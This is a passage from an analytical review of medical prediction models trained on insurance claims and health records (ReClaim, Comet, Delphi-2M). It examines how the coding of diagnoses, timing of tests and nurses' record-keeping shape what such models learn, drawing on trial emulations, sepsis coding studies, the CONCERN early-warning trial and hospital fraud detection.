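ReClaim performed best every time. Its lead over LightGBM was largest for rare diseases, at 0.169 on the claims up to 2022, compared with 0.092 for all diseases. That fits the argument for scale, because a model built for one rare disease has few cases to learn from, while ReClaim can also use what it learned from all the other patients.

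ReClaim's lead over Delphi is harder to interpret. Delphi received only diagnoses and basic demographics, but ReClaim also had drugs, procedures and costs, many of which reflect what a doctor already suspected. The lead also shrank outside the claims data, from 0.062 to 0.036 at Stanford and to 0.020 at Yale, about a third of its original size. The hospital records contain no costs, so ReClaim lacked one of its inputs there.

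The drop on later claims is larger than either drop between institutions. Longer forecasts may explain part of it, since the model could use no data from after 2022 and its AUC falls to 0.611 when it predicts five years ahead. But LightGBM did no better than guessing on the later claims, and the causes of disease cannot have changed that much in so short a time. Some of what it had learned was probably specific to the earlier records.

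ReClaim also forecast the cost of each person's care in the following year, and explained 37% of the variation, compared with 28% for LightGBM. For an insurer predicting what it will pay, there is little of the usual gap between record and activity, because later claims show the true amount.

### What more scale adds

Making ReClaim larger helped only a little. Ma and colleagues pretrained it at three sizes, and the mean AUC rose from 0.605 at 140 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to 0.618 at 1.7 billion. Post-training the largest version then added 0.138, about ten times as much, using less than 0.1% of the records. Before post-training, that version performed worse than both Delphi and LightGBM.

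Ma and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already given the model a general picture of patients' health and that post-training directed it toward predicting disease. This is plausible, since 100,000 records contain few examples of most rare conditions. Testing a model with only the post-training would show how much of the final accuracy depends on the other 118 million records.

The strongest evidence for scale comes from Epic Systems, the company behind the sepsis model. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained the Comet models, later renamed Curiosity, on 115 billion events from 118 million patients. The events came from Cosmos, which pools records from 310 health systems that use Epic's software. These clinical records include laboratory results, so they are richer than claims.

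The researchers first worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training data. They found that the best model size and the best amount of data both grow as powers of the computing available, with exponents of 0.520 and 0.512. With four times the computing, a developer should therefore roughly double both. The exponents for ordinary text are nearly the same, at 0.49 and 0.51.

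They then trained models with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters and tested them on 78 tasks. Comet generates many possible futures for a patient and uses the share that contain an event as the probability of that event. Performance rose with model size on nearly every task and showed no sign of leveling off on most. On most tasks, the largest model matched or beat models built for a single task. For example, it predicted readmission within 30 days with an AUC of 0.770, against 0.717 for the best specialized model. For new disease in the general population, Comet had the higher AUC for only one of six diseases, but it did better on all six by a measure that gives more weight to finding rare cases without false alarms.

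Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026) found in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* that the gains stopped sooner. They trained five models, with between 2.2 million and 101 million parameters, on claims data from 2.3 million patients at 32 hospitals. They tuned each model to predict two diagnoses, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, and two new prescriptions, amlodipine for blood pressure and pregabalin for nerve pain. The two largest models were best at predicting the diagnoses. For the prescriptions, the best model had only 11 million parameters, and the largest took more than four times as long to train. Yet larger models had kept doing better at the pretraining task of filling in hidden entries.

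The two studies may not conflict. Waxler and colleagues increased the training data along with the model, whereas Aratake and colleagues used the same patients for every model and tuned each on at most 1,000 labeled patients. Their largest model was also smaller than the middle-sized Comet. The difference between diagnoses and prescriptions is still informative because it arose within one dataset. Aratake and colleagues suggest that clinical guidelines largely determine who starts a drug, so even a small model can learn the pattern. If so, the part of a record that follows rules is easy to learn, and larger models pick up something less regular, which could be the course of an illness or the coding habits of 32 hospitals.

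### The test labels are also codes

The AUCs for ReClaim cannot show which of these a model has learned. In its tests, "disease onset" always means the first appearance of a diagnosis code. Ma and colleagues did not confirm any outcome by chart review, in either the claims or the two sets of hospital records. They acknowledge that claims "reflect coding practices and financial incentives that may introduce systematic bias". Where codes for related conditions overlap, they advise readers to take the AUCs as measuring how well the model predicts diagnoses as recorded in claims.

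ReClaim's success at Stanford and Yale therefore cannot show that it learned disease, for the same reason that the Danish test could not show this for Delphi-2M. The evidence for ReClaim is weaker, because Stanford and Yale choose codes from the same list, under the same federal guidelines, as the hospitals whose claims are in MarketScan, whereas Denmark at least has a different health system.

Treating the first code as the start of a disease can also make an old case look new. Suppose a man has had diabetes for ten years and changes jobs. His new insurer's records show a year of metformin prescriptions before any claim lists diabetes. In ReClaim's test he would count as a new case, and the model could "predict" his diabetes from the drug he takes for it. The definition also affects the comparison group, which for prediabetes included people with a code for type 2 diabetes but none for prediabetes.

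Comet has much the same weakness. Waxler and colleagues defined diseases mainly by ICD codes, which they concede do not always match what happened. The largest Comet model often predicted a raised risk of the correct liver or joint disease weeks before the diagnosis, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether the prediction came from early signs of disease or from tests that doctors had already begun.

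A few of Comet's targets are better. For patients starting a new diabetes drug, it predicted the result of their next HbA1c test, which measures average blood sugar over recent months. That result depends less on a doctor's suspicions, because a laboratory produces it and guidelines recommend the test two to four months after any change of drug. Comet beat the specialized models on most of its diabetes tasks, which included predicting HbA1c. But the patients starting a new drug already had a diagnosis, so this is little evidence that Comet can find people whom doctors have missed.

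### Checking for bias with unrelated conditions

Ma and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on predicting diagnoses. Researchers often use claims to compare two drugs, but doctors do not prescribe at random, so the patients on each drug may differ from the start. Researchers usually adjust for this with a propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with a given history would receive one drug rather than the other. They pair patients who have similar scores but took different drugs, then compare their outcomes.

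Researchers can measure how much bias remains by using negative controls, which are outcomes that neither drug should affect. The team's list includes sprained ankles, ingrown toenails and earwax. If people on one drug have more sprained ankles than their matched partners on the other, the groups must still differ in something besides the drug, perhaps in how often they see a doctor.

The team applied this test to 7,246 people with type 2 diabetes who had started a GLP-1, SGLT-2 or DPP-4 drug. They calculated propensity scores from standard information such as age, diagnoses and medications, then recalculated them after adding a numerical summary of each patient's history from either Delphi or ReClaim. The table shows the average size of the remaining error, with zero meaning no bias. The scale is logarithmic, so 0.16 corresponds to an error of about 17% in the comparison of the two drugs,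 and 0.04 to about 4%.

| Drugs compared | Standard information | With Delphi | With ReClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 and DPP-4 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| GLP-1 and SGLT-2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| SGLT-2 and DPP-4 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

This supports the view better than the AUCs do, because ReClaim's summaries helped correct a conclusion rather than only predict another code. The controls are also codes, which is partly an advantage. Patients who see doctors more often collect more codes of every kind, including codes for earwax, so the test can detect that kind of recording bias. ReClaim may have reduced the error because it had learned how much contact each patient has with the health system.

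Negative controls cannot detect a bias that affects only the outcome of interest. After matching with ReClaim, 5 of 927 people on GLP-1 drugs received a code for schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder, compared with 19 of 927 on DPP-4 drugs. Even after the team corrected for the remaining error, the rate on GLP-1 drugs was a quarter of the rate on DPP-4 drugs (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.67). A diabetes drug is unlikely to prevent three-quarters of psychotic illness. More plausibly, doctors gave GLP-1 drugs less often to people who already had a psychotic illness, which a negative control such as sprained ankles would not reveal.

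### Repeating randomized trials in claims data

A randomized trial offers a much better check, because researchers assign the drugs at random and follow the outcomes directly. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using only claims. One of the project's three databases was MarketScan, the source of ReClaim's training data.

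For each trial, the team used codes and prescriptions to reproduce the rules on who could take part, which drugs to compare and what to count as an outcome. They matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered their plan before looking at the results. In LEADER, a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, patients on the drug had heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths at 0.87 times the rate of patients on placebo. The claims gave a ratio of 0.57 before matching, which would have made the drug look far better than it is, and 0.82 after matching.

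The team later divided the trials into 16 that they had imitated closely and 16 in which claims data could not reproduce some important part of the design.

| | All 32 trials | 16 close imitations | 16 loose imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and claims results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Claims result within the trial's confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
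| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The impressive figures for close imitations are a best case. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials whose drugs and outcomes they could find in claims, and they separated close imitations from loose ones after the fact. The correlation for all the trials ranged from 0.44 to 0.86 when they left out one or two unusual results. Two trials deserve extra weight because they were still running when the team produced its estimates. The results of both later matched the claims estimates on all three yes-or-no measures in the table.

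These comparisons also need less complete records than most uses of a model would. Events were mostly rarer in the claims than in the trials, which could mean that the patients in the claims were healthier or that the codes missed some events. If claims capture 70% of heart attacks among patients on either drug, both rates are too low by the same proportion, but the ratio between them is still right. The error doesn't cancel when a model estimates one person's risk of a heart attack, so that estimate would be too low.

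*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) looks for the reasons behind the failures. Across 29 of the trials, three features accounted for almost all the disagreement beyond chance, though with so few trials the finding is tentative. Only one is plainly a gap in the records. Claims do not list drugs given in hospital, so the imitation had to begin after discharge. The other two concern differences between trials and ordinary care. Some drugs take a long time to work, and patients outside trials often stop taking them too soon. Some trials also made patients give up their usual medication at the start, which doctors would not normally do. One of these, IMPACT, tested inhalers for chronic lung disease. It found a benefit, with a ratio of 0.85, whereas the claims pointed to harm, at 1.13.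 In such cases the claims may accurately record something the trial did not study.

Agreement is weaker across a wider range of studies. In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gathered 106 attempts to reproduce a trial from existing data, about half of them using claims. The correlation with the trial results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 close imitations. Across all data sources, the errors nearly canceled out, and the ratios were on average 3% lower than in the trials, a gap that could be chance. In the 50 attempts that used claims, the ratios were 11% lower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 19%. The review describes this as underestimating the treatment effect, but by its own definition a lower ratio means fewer bad outcomes on the treatment, so for a drug that works, the claims would exaggerate the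 benefit. Adding more claims of the same kind would not remove an error in one direction.

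## The view that the record-keeping is useful in itself

On the third view, a model that has learned the record-keeping has already learned something useful. Bias in the records matters to a researcher who wants to know what a drug does, but much less to someone who wants to know what doctors and nurses were thinking or what they will write down next.

One argument for this view is that people's choices about what to record reflect their judgment. An experienced doctor may notice that a patient looks gray or answers slowly. No form has a field for these signs, but if they lead her to order a blood test in the middle of the night, the record will include the order. A model can then learn from a judgment she never wrote down. Some users, such as insurers planning for next year's bills, also want to predict the record itself. This is why ReClaim's cost forecasts avoided most of the usual gap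 between record and activity.

### What the timing of a blood test reveals

The model that used only first-day charges predicted outcomes well from clinicians' decisions, but its data included no test results to compare with those decisions. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared the two for 272 common laboratory tests. They used the records of 669,452 patients who visited two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006, and tried to predict whether each patient was still alive three years after that period ended.

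They first ignored the results and looked only at whether each patient had been tested. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that having had a test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, presumably because doctors test people they are worried about. For the other 22, patients who had the test were less likely to die. These included cholesterol and PSA (a screening test for prostate cancer), which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups.

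Next, the researchers randomly picked one result for each test a patient had taken, along with the previous result of that test if there was one. One model received the values and whether they were abnormally high or low. Another received the hour and weekday of the orders and the time between them. Both also received the patient's age, sex and race. At least one kind of information improved the predictions for 174 tests, and timing did better than results for 118 of them (68%).

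The white blood cell count, which can reveal an infection, is one example. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. At 4 p.m., the survival rate was 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. A normal result at 4 a.m. was therefore a worse sign than an abnormal result at 4 p.m. Patients tested at 4 a.m. are more likely to be staying in the hospital, but this explained only some of the difference.

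The 68% figure depends on having two tests to compare. When the models used a single test, its result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests, and the hour was best for 104. With two tests, the best single predictor was most often the time between them, so much of the advantage seems to come from how soon a doctor repeats a test. Each comparison also looked at the timing and results of only one kind of test, so timing might not beat a full set of results from many different tests.

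For 127 of the 210 tests with enough pairs to study, the best model used both timing and results. This is a better argument for the third view than comparing timing with results, because it means doctors' decisions contain information that the results do not.

### Turning nurses' worries into a warning

A model that tells a doctor what she already suspects is of little use to her, which was the complaint about Epic's first sepsis model, but the same information may be new to a colleague. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, observe that nurses often recognize that a patient is getting worse through intuition rather than routine vital signs. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a worrying number in red. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* points out that electronic records have no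 equivalent, and that colleagues rarely read the comments where nurses note their concerns.

CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospital patients, is meant to convey nurses' worries about them. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, it analyzes how often and when nurses assess each patient, and produces a new risk score every hour. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on him more often, so the score rises without her having to raise an alarm.

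Researchers tested CONCERN in a randomized trial covering about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units in two health systems. They assigned whole units to use the system or continue usual care. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes medical research for doctors, reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the CONCERN units and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, a page from the developers' own department, puts the reduction in the risk of death at 35.6%. The raw rates imply a 42% reduction, so the 35.6% figure presumably adjusts for differences between the units. Hospital stays were 11.2% shorter.

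Patients in the CONCERN units also had a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. This may be part of how the system saved lives, if its warnings led doctors to move patients sooner. But intensive care is expensive, and some of the extra transfers may have been unnecessary.

The trial is better evidence than a high AUC because it measured what happened when staff used the predictions, and a death in hospital does not depend on how anyone codes it. But the trial cannot show that the nurses' record-keeping patterns were essential, because the comparison units had no equivalent score from another source. Staff might have benefited from any hourly reminder to look at their sickest patients. However, NEJM Journal Watch notes that warning systems based on vital signs and laboratory results have had mixed success, which makes that explanation less likely.

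### How much of a prediction comes from testing patterns

Most models receive test results and testing patterns together, so their developers need a way to tell how much each contributes. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) show how to check in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*. They trained a transformer on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital. The model used 10 to 30 days of results to predict which of 162 diagnoses, such as kidney disease and infections, would newly appear in a patient's record within two years.

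The researchers compared the full model with one given only the number of measurements a patient had and the period they covered. They also shuffled the tests' identities, so that a creatinine value might appear in place of a sodium value. This scrambles the medical meaning of the results but leaves the total amount of testing unchanged.

| Information available | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.734 |
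| Number of measurements and period covered | 0.649 |
| Full model with test identities shuffled | 0.57 |

The model with only the counts and dates achieved 64% of the full model's margin over guessing. Test results carry some of the same information as testing patterns, so, as with the charges-only model, this does not mean the full model got 64% of its accuracy from those patterns. The cut-down model probably also had patients' age and sex as inputs, which would have improved its predictions. The shuffled version kept only 30% of the margin, but the misplaced values may have pushed its predictions in the wrong direction as well as removing information.

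Lübberstedt and colleagues conclude that the predictions depend on the test values rather than on doctors' decisions to order the tests. That seems mostly fair for this model, partly because they designed it to hide those decisions. They used only 39 routine tests, which doctors usually order in panels, so a sodium result rarely means that somebody suspected a sodium problem. A second model filled in any missing values, so the main model's input did not show which tests a doctor had chosen on a given day.

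They also checked whether doctors had ordered some of the tests because they already suspected the diagnosis. When they excluded diagnoses recorded within 90 days of the last results, the AUC for death hardly changed, while the AUC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. Predicting infections therefore relied more on tests taken shortly before the diagnosis, though the exclusion also removed some patients who get repeated infections.

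### Finding hospitals that overbill

In fraud detection, investigators want to understand the billing itself. Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, in *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?*, ranked 2,207 hospitals by how suspicious their Medicare bills looked, using 7.3 million claims from 2017. Their unsupervised method learns from the claims without any examples of known fraud. It assumes that honest hospitals mostly bill like similar hospitals, and that a departure is more suspicious if it brings in money.

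They combined three kinds of detector. One looks for hospitals that use small groups of diagnosis and procedure codes in unusual ways. Another compares each hospital's payment groups with those of peers that offer similar services or treat patients with similar chronic conditions. It calculates

excess spending per stay = Σ price of group × (hospital's share of stays in group − peers' share)

where the sum covers all payment groups. Suppose there are only two groups, paying $6,000 and $9,000, and the hospital puts 50% of its stays in the expensive one while its peers put 30% there. The excess is $9,000 × 0.2 − $6,000 × 0.2, or $600 per stay. The last detector estimates how much each hospital adds to a patient's costs after accounting for five years of medical history. Together the detectors produce eight rankings, which the researchers merge by a voting procedure.

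To check the final list, they searched thousands of Justice Department press releases about Medicare for the hospitals' names. About 1 in 12 hospitals appeared in them. Among the 50 most suspicious hospitals, 21 appeared, nearly five times the overall rate. The check is reasonably independent of the method because the department had rarely found these cases by analyzing claims. Of the 449 press releases that named hospitals in the study, 55% mentioned a whistleblower and 3% data.

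Still, the press releases are a rough guide to who overbilled. Many fraudulent hospitals have probably never faced a case, so some apparent false alarms may be correct. But the researchers also matched the names of hospital chains, so a hospital could count as a success because of a case against another hospital in its chain. The advantage over random selection fell to 3 times when they excluded patients who had been in private Medicare plans, and to 1.4 times when they used only claims that began in the emergency room. Emergency patients have less choice of hospital, so the second result may mean that some hospitals on the main list looked suspicious because sicker people chose them, although that test also used a smaller sample.

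A model can predict what a hospital will charge from past bills alone, but investigators can't show that the hospital charged too much without knowing how ill its patients were. Shekhar and colleagues estimate this from medical histories, which also come from claims. If local hospitals have exaggerated their patients' illnesses for years, the histories could make high bills look justified. And if every hospital overbills in the same way, comparing hospitals won't reveal it. Shekhar and colleagues therefore offer their ranking as a guide to which hospitals to audit, not as proof of fraud.

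### When people act on the predictions

The third view assumes that people keep recording as they did when the model learned from their records. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on the timing of tests might work only at the hospitals that supplied its data, and that developers would need to update it as practice changed. For example, if a hospital moved its routine blood draws to 4 a.m., many stable patients would have tests at that hour, and a model trained before the change would rate them as in danger.

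Using a model's predictions can change the record-keeping it learned from. Suppose a high CONCERN score leads a nurse to check a patient every hour instead of every four. Because the system treats frequent checks as a sign of worry, the score could stay high while the patient recovers. Nurses might also learn which entries raise the score, then add some to get a doctor's attention or leave some out to avoid an alarm.

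Successful warnings can also distort the data used to train the next version of the model. Suppose nurses are closely watching 100 patients, 10 of whom would die without a warning. If the warnings save four of them, the new records will show six deaths. A model retrained on those records would link close watching to a lower risk of death than before, even though the risk without warnings hasn't changed.

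Changes made for other reasons could have similar effects. AMIA, the US association for medical informatics, runs a campaign called 25x5 to reduce the burden of clinical documentation. The campaign's chair, Sarah Rossetti, also co-leads the CONCERN study. Removing compulsory entries might make nurses' worries easier to detect, but the system would lose its signal without the optional entries nurses add when they are worried.

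According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, the CONCERN trial lasted a year, and fewer patients died in the units that used the system. This is somewhat reassuring, because a year gave nurses time to adapt to the system. The trial doesn't show whether the benefit would last through several years of new habits and retraining.

Hospitals that overbill have a stronger motive to adapt. If they learned which codes had led to audits, they could switch to others. The method needs no list of past offenders, so investigators could rerun the detectors on newer claims, but they would struggle if most hospitals made the same switch.

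### Predicting, warning and explaining

How useful the record-keeping is in itself depends on what the prediction is for. For example, a model might learn that patients who have a blood test at 4 a.m. are more likely to die.

The view most directly supports a hospital using that pattern to predict what its staff will record, such as how many days of intensive care they will bill next month. The hospital does not need to know why the tests took place at night, and it can compare each forecast with the later bills, so it will soon notice if habits change.

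Warning a clinician is harder, because the warning has to reach someone who does not already share the worry, or combine clues that no one person had noticed. CONCERN's trial supports the view for this use, but accuracy on past records alone would not have been enough to support it. Lübberstedt and colleagues, who used only past records, say their study does not show that acting on their model's predictions would change outcomes.

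The view does not support using record-keeping patterns to explain a disease. The hour of a blood test does not cause illness, and a doctor could not improve a patient's chances by waiting until the afternoon to test. Both bodies and hospitals have daily rhythms, such as the fall in blood pressure at night and the routines of a ward. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) warn in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* that ward routines create 24-hour patterns that have little or nothing to do with biology, and that records document what happened and when, but not why. More records would not necessarily separate the biological patterns from the hospital's. Shahin and colleagues prove that when the decision to test depends on what the test measures, the records cannot determine what untested patients' results would have been.

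## How far diagnosis codes depart from medical charts

The three views rest partly on different guesses about how closely codes match patients' illnesses and whether that match changes over time. Researchers have measured this many times by comparing codes with chart reviews, and more recently also by applying fixed rules to the laboratory results and treatments in electronic records.

### What 280 comparisons found

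*Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 280 studies that checked diagnosis codes against another source, usually medical charts. The studies differed too much to average, so the review reports the range that covers the middle half of the results. Its measures include specificity, which is the share of people without a condition whose records correctly show no code for it, and negative predictive value, which is the share of people without the code who don't have the condition.

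| Measure | Middle half of results |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 44% to 91% |
| PPV | 59% to 91% |
| Specificity | 90% to 99.6% |
| Negative predictive value | 90% to 99.5% |

The values in the last two rows look better than they are because most people don't have most diseases. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and its code has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. The code appears in the records of 140 patients with the disease and 490 of the 9,800 without it, so only 22% of patients with the code have the disease. The negative predictive value is 99.4%, even though the code misses 60 of the 200 cases. With a specificity of 99%, there would be only 98 false codes, and the positive predictive value would rise from 22% to 59%.

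A model trained on diagnosis codes treats each patient with the code for a disease as a positive example and everyone else as a negative one. In most of these studies, more than half of the positive examples would be correct. The negative examples would include many people who have the disease, and training would push the model to give them low scores.

Label quality also depends on the disease. For cancers, the middle half of the sensitivities ranged from 70% to 99.9%. For hormonal, nutritional and metabolic diseases, a group that includes diabetes, it ranged from 18% to 94%, although only seven studies covered them. Delphi-2M and ReClaim each predict more than a thousand diseases, so their average AUCs combine results for diseases with fairly good labels and diseases with poor ones.

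Almost three-quarters of the studies came from the United States, Canada and Australia, and only two came from outside high-income countries. They most often used data from 2005 to 2013, and researchers have published fewer each year since 2021. The codes that the newest models learn from have therefore been checked less than older ones. The ranges also mix diseases, places and dates, so they don't show whether one code in one place keeps the same meaning.

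### Kidney failure in two Boston hospitals

Rhee, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, followed the same codes at two Boston teaching hospitals from 2005 to 2013. They studied adults whose doctors had ordered a blood culture, which suggests that someone suspected an infection. They compared the codes for acute kidney failure with a fixed rule, which a patient met if creatinine reached at least 2.0 milligrams per deciliter and at least 1.5 times the patient's lowest recent value.

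The number of these patients with a kidney failure code rose from 322 per 10,000 adult admissions of any kind in 2005 to 547 in 2013. The number who met the creatinine rule fell from 354 to 260, though the yearly figures varied enough that the decline could be chance. A researcher with only the codes would have concluded that kidney failure had become 70% more common.

Over the same period, the sensitivity of the codes rose from 59.3% to 87.5%, while their PPV fell from 65.2% to 41.5%. These figures can be used to calculate where the extra codes came from. In 2005, 354 patients met the rule, and 210 of them (59.3%) had a code. The other 112 codes belonged to patients who did not meet the rule. The same calculation for 2013 gives the second column.

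| Patients per 10,000 adult admissions | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, and met the creatinine rule | 210 | 227 |
| Code, but did not meet the rule | 112 | 320 |
| Met the rule, but no code | 144 | 33 |

The number of patients who had a code and met the rule barely changed. Of the 225 additional codes, 208 went to patients who did not meet the rule.

Many of those 208 codes were probably not errors. The team deliberately chose a rule so strict that patients who met it had kidney failure by almost any definition. The 74-year-old with pneumonia described earlier, whose creatinine was 1.3 and then fell to 1.0, would not come close to meeting it, although her doctor could properly diagnose a kidney injury. In 2007 an international group proposed that a creatinine rise of 0.3 count as the first stage of kidney injury, whereas earlier criteria had required a 1.5-fold increase. Doctors who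 adopted the new definition would have begun diagnosing patients they would previously have left out. Medicare changed its payment groups the same year, which also gave hospitals a financial reason to record such cases.

Whatever the reason, the code came to cover milder cases. The average rise in creatinine among patients who had it fell from 1.99 to 1.49. A model trained on the 2005 codes would have predicted too few codes in 2013, and one trained on all nine years would have learned a mixture of the two meanings. More years of data would not have solved this unless the model could also account for how coding had changed.

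Codes for most other kinds of organ failure also grew faster than the clinical evidence for them. Codes for shock roughly quadrupled, while the share of patients receiving drugs to raise blood pressure or support the heart rose by about a quarter. The exception was low platelet count, where codes and laboratory evidence both rose by about 40%. Rhee and colleagues point out that this condition was not on Medicare's list of major complications, which affect payment the most.

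The change in coding also made treatment look more successful. Among patients with suspected infection and any code for organ failure, the death rate fell from 17.9% to 14.7%. Among those with clinical signs of organ failure, it fell only from 14.1% to 13.8%, which could be chance. The coded group had come to include milder cases, the same effect that cast doubt on the reported finding that Epic's sepsis model reduced deaths.

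### Sepsis in American hospitals

A much larger study found a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the two hospitals, both in one city, were unusual. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) used clinical records from 409 hospitals to estimate how common sepsis was in 2014. To study trends from 2009 to 2014, it used 7.8 million admissions to a smaller group of hospitals, at least 84 in each year. Its clinical rule for sepsis required a blood culture, usually at least four days of antibiotics, and a sign of organ failure, such as a doubling of creatinine or the start of mechanical ventilation.

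Sepsis rose by 0.6% a year by this rule, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. It rose by 10.3% a year according to the codes for severe sepsis and septic shock. Over five years, these rates compound to increases of about 3% and about 63%.

Better detection explains only part of the growth in sepsis codes. Among patients who met the clinical rule, the share with a sepsis code rose only from 24.9% to 30.5%, so many of the new codes probably went to patients who did not meet the rule.

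The researchers also had doctors review 510 charts. The sepsis codes had a sensitivity of 32% and a PPV of 75%, while the clinical rule scored about 70% on both. To find more cases, researchers often also count patients who have one code for an infection and another for organ failure. This raised the sensitivity to 66% but lowered the PPV to 31%. A developer could therefore train on labels that miss about two-thirds of sepsis cases, or on labels that are wrong for more than two-thirds of the patients they mark as having sepsis.

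Many models predict deaths in hospital, but the number of these deaths depends on discharge practices as well as survival. By the clinical rule, the hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 3.3% a year. But hospitals were also discharging more of these patients to hospice care, and there was no clear change in deaths and hospice discharges counted together. A model trained on hospital deaths could register a change in where people die as an improvement in survival.

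### Hong Kong, where the codes fell

Codes don't always grow faster than disease, so researchers can't correct a coded trend simply by reducing it. In Hong Kong, that would have made the estimate worse. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar clinical rule to 13.5 million admissions at the city's public hospitals between 2009 and 2018. By that rule, after adjustment for age and sex, sepsis rose by 2.8% a year, from 623 to 756 cases per 100,000 people. According to the codes, it fell by 2.9% or 4.0% a year, depending on which codes the researchers counted.

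The codes were also much less complete than in the United States. In a review of 500 charts of patients with infections, various sets of codes had sensitivities of 5% to 15%, compared with 84% for the clinical rule. Ling and colleagues suggest that this is because Hong Kong's hospitals lack dedicated coding teams, provide little coding training, and do not depend on the codes for public funding. They did not test these explanations, all of which concern how diagnoses are recorded rather than the patients.

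| Yearly change in sepsis | By codes | By clinical rule |
|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, 2009–2014 | +10.3% | +0.6% |
| Hong Kong, 2009–2018 | −4.0% | +2.8% |

The gap between codes and charts therefore varies in direction as well as size. A model trained on records from one of these places would learn a trend that conflicts with the trend in the other's records, and neither would match what happened to patients.

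### Ten German hospitals under one payment system

Coding also varies between hospitals that follow the same national rules. Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, reviewed 10,334 charts from ten German hospitals with the same payment system. The codes identified 34% of severe sepsis cases (sepsis with organ failure) overall, but this ranged from 11% to 59% between hospitals.

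Much of the information was lost before coders saw the charts. In half of the severe cases, nobody had written the word "sepsis" in the chart, and only 8% of these patients received the correct code, compared with 62% when the word appeared. Schwarzkopf and colleagues think coders often omitted the code even when the chart mentioned sepsis because the diagnosis frequently brings a German hospital no extra money.

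The team then tested how these errors affect comparisons of hospitals by their death rates from sepsis. They first calculated each hospital's rate from the charts, adjusting for how ill its patients were. When they kept the cases found in the charts but took the patients' other illnesses from codes, the new rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the originals. When they also used codes to decide who had sepsis, the correlation fell to 0.09. That last figure is imprecise because there were only ten hospitals, but the drop is large. Codes for patients' other illnesses were often wrong too, but those errors had much less effect on the rates than errors in deciding which patients had sepsis. Codes are used the same way, to decide which patients count as cases, when they serve as a model's labels.

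The codes also identified a larger share of sepsis cases, of any severity, among patients treated in intensive care (40%) than among other patients (17%). Mellhammar, Wollter and colleagues report a similar pattern in southern Sweden in *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* (2023). According to chart review, 4.1% of hospital patients had sepsis in 2019, but only 1.0% had a code for it. Patients with a code were more likely to have been in intensive care. Among patients with a code, 18.9% died within 30 days, compared with 15.5% of all patients with sepsis, though this difference could be due to chance.

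This uneven sensitivity undermines the argument that a model can rank patients correctly despite bad codes. A model trained on these codes would rate intensive care patients as higher risks than equally septic patients on an ordinary ward. The ranking might still suit a hospital that mainly wants to find its sickest patients, but it would be less useful for early warning, because staff would want to identify ward patients before they needed intensive care.

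### A form with four spaces

In Japan's national payment system for acute-care hospitals, the treating doctor enters the diagnoses, not a professional coder. The form has separate fields for the main diagnosis and a few others, but it allows at most four comorbidities, the other conditions a patient already had on admission.

Yamana, Moriwaki and colleagues (2017), in *Validity of diagnoses, procedures, and laboratory data in Japanese administrative data*, compared administrative forms with the charts of 315 patients at four hospitals for 16 serious conditions, including heart failure, diabetes and dementia. Specificity was above 96% for all 16, so doctors rarely recorded a disease that the chart did not support. Sensitivity, the share of cases in the charts that the forms also listed, ranged from 84% for cancer to zero for paralysis of the legs or one side of the body, which reviewers found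 in the charts of 14 patients.

A third of the patients had all four spaces on the form filled. Of these patients, 51.9% had at least one of the 16 conditions missing from the form, compared with 34.9% of the others. The limit may not explain the whole difference, because doctors also have more conditions to forget when a patient has more diseases. Patients with all four spaces filled were also more likely to have a condition on the form that the reviewers could not find in the chart, which a shortage of space would not cause.

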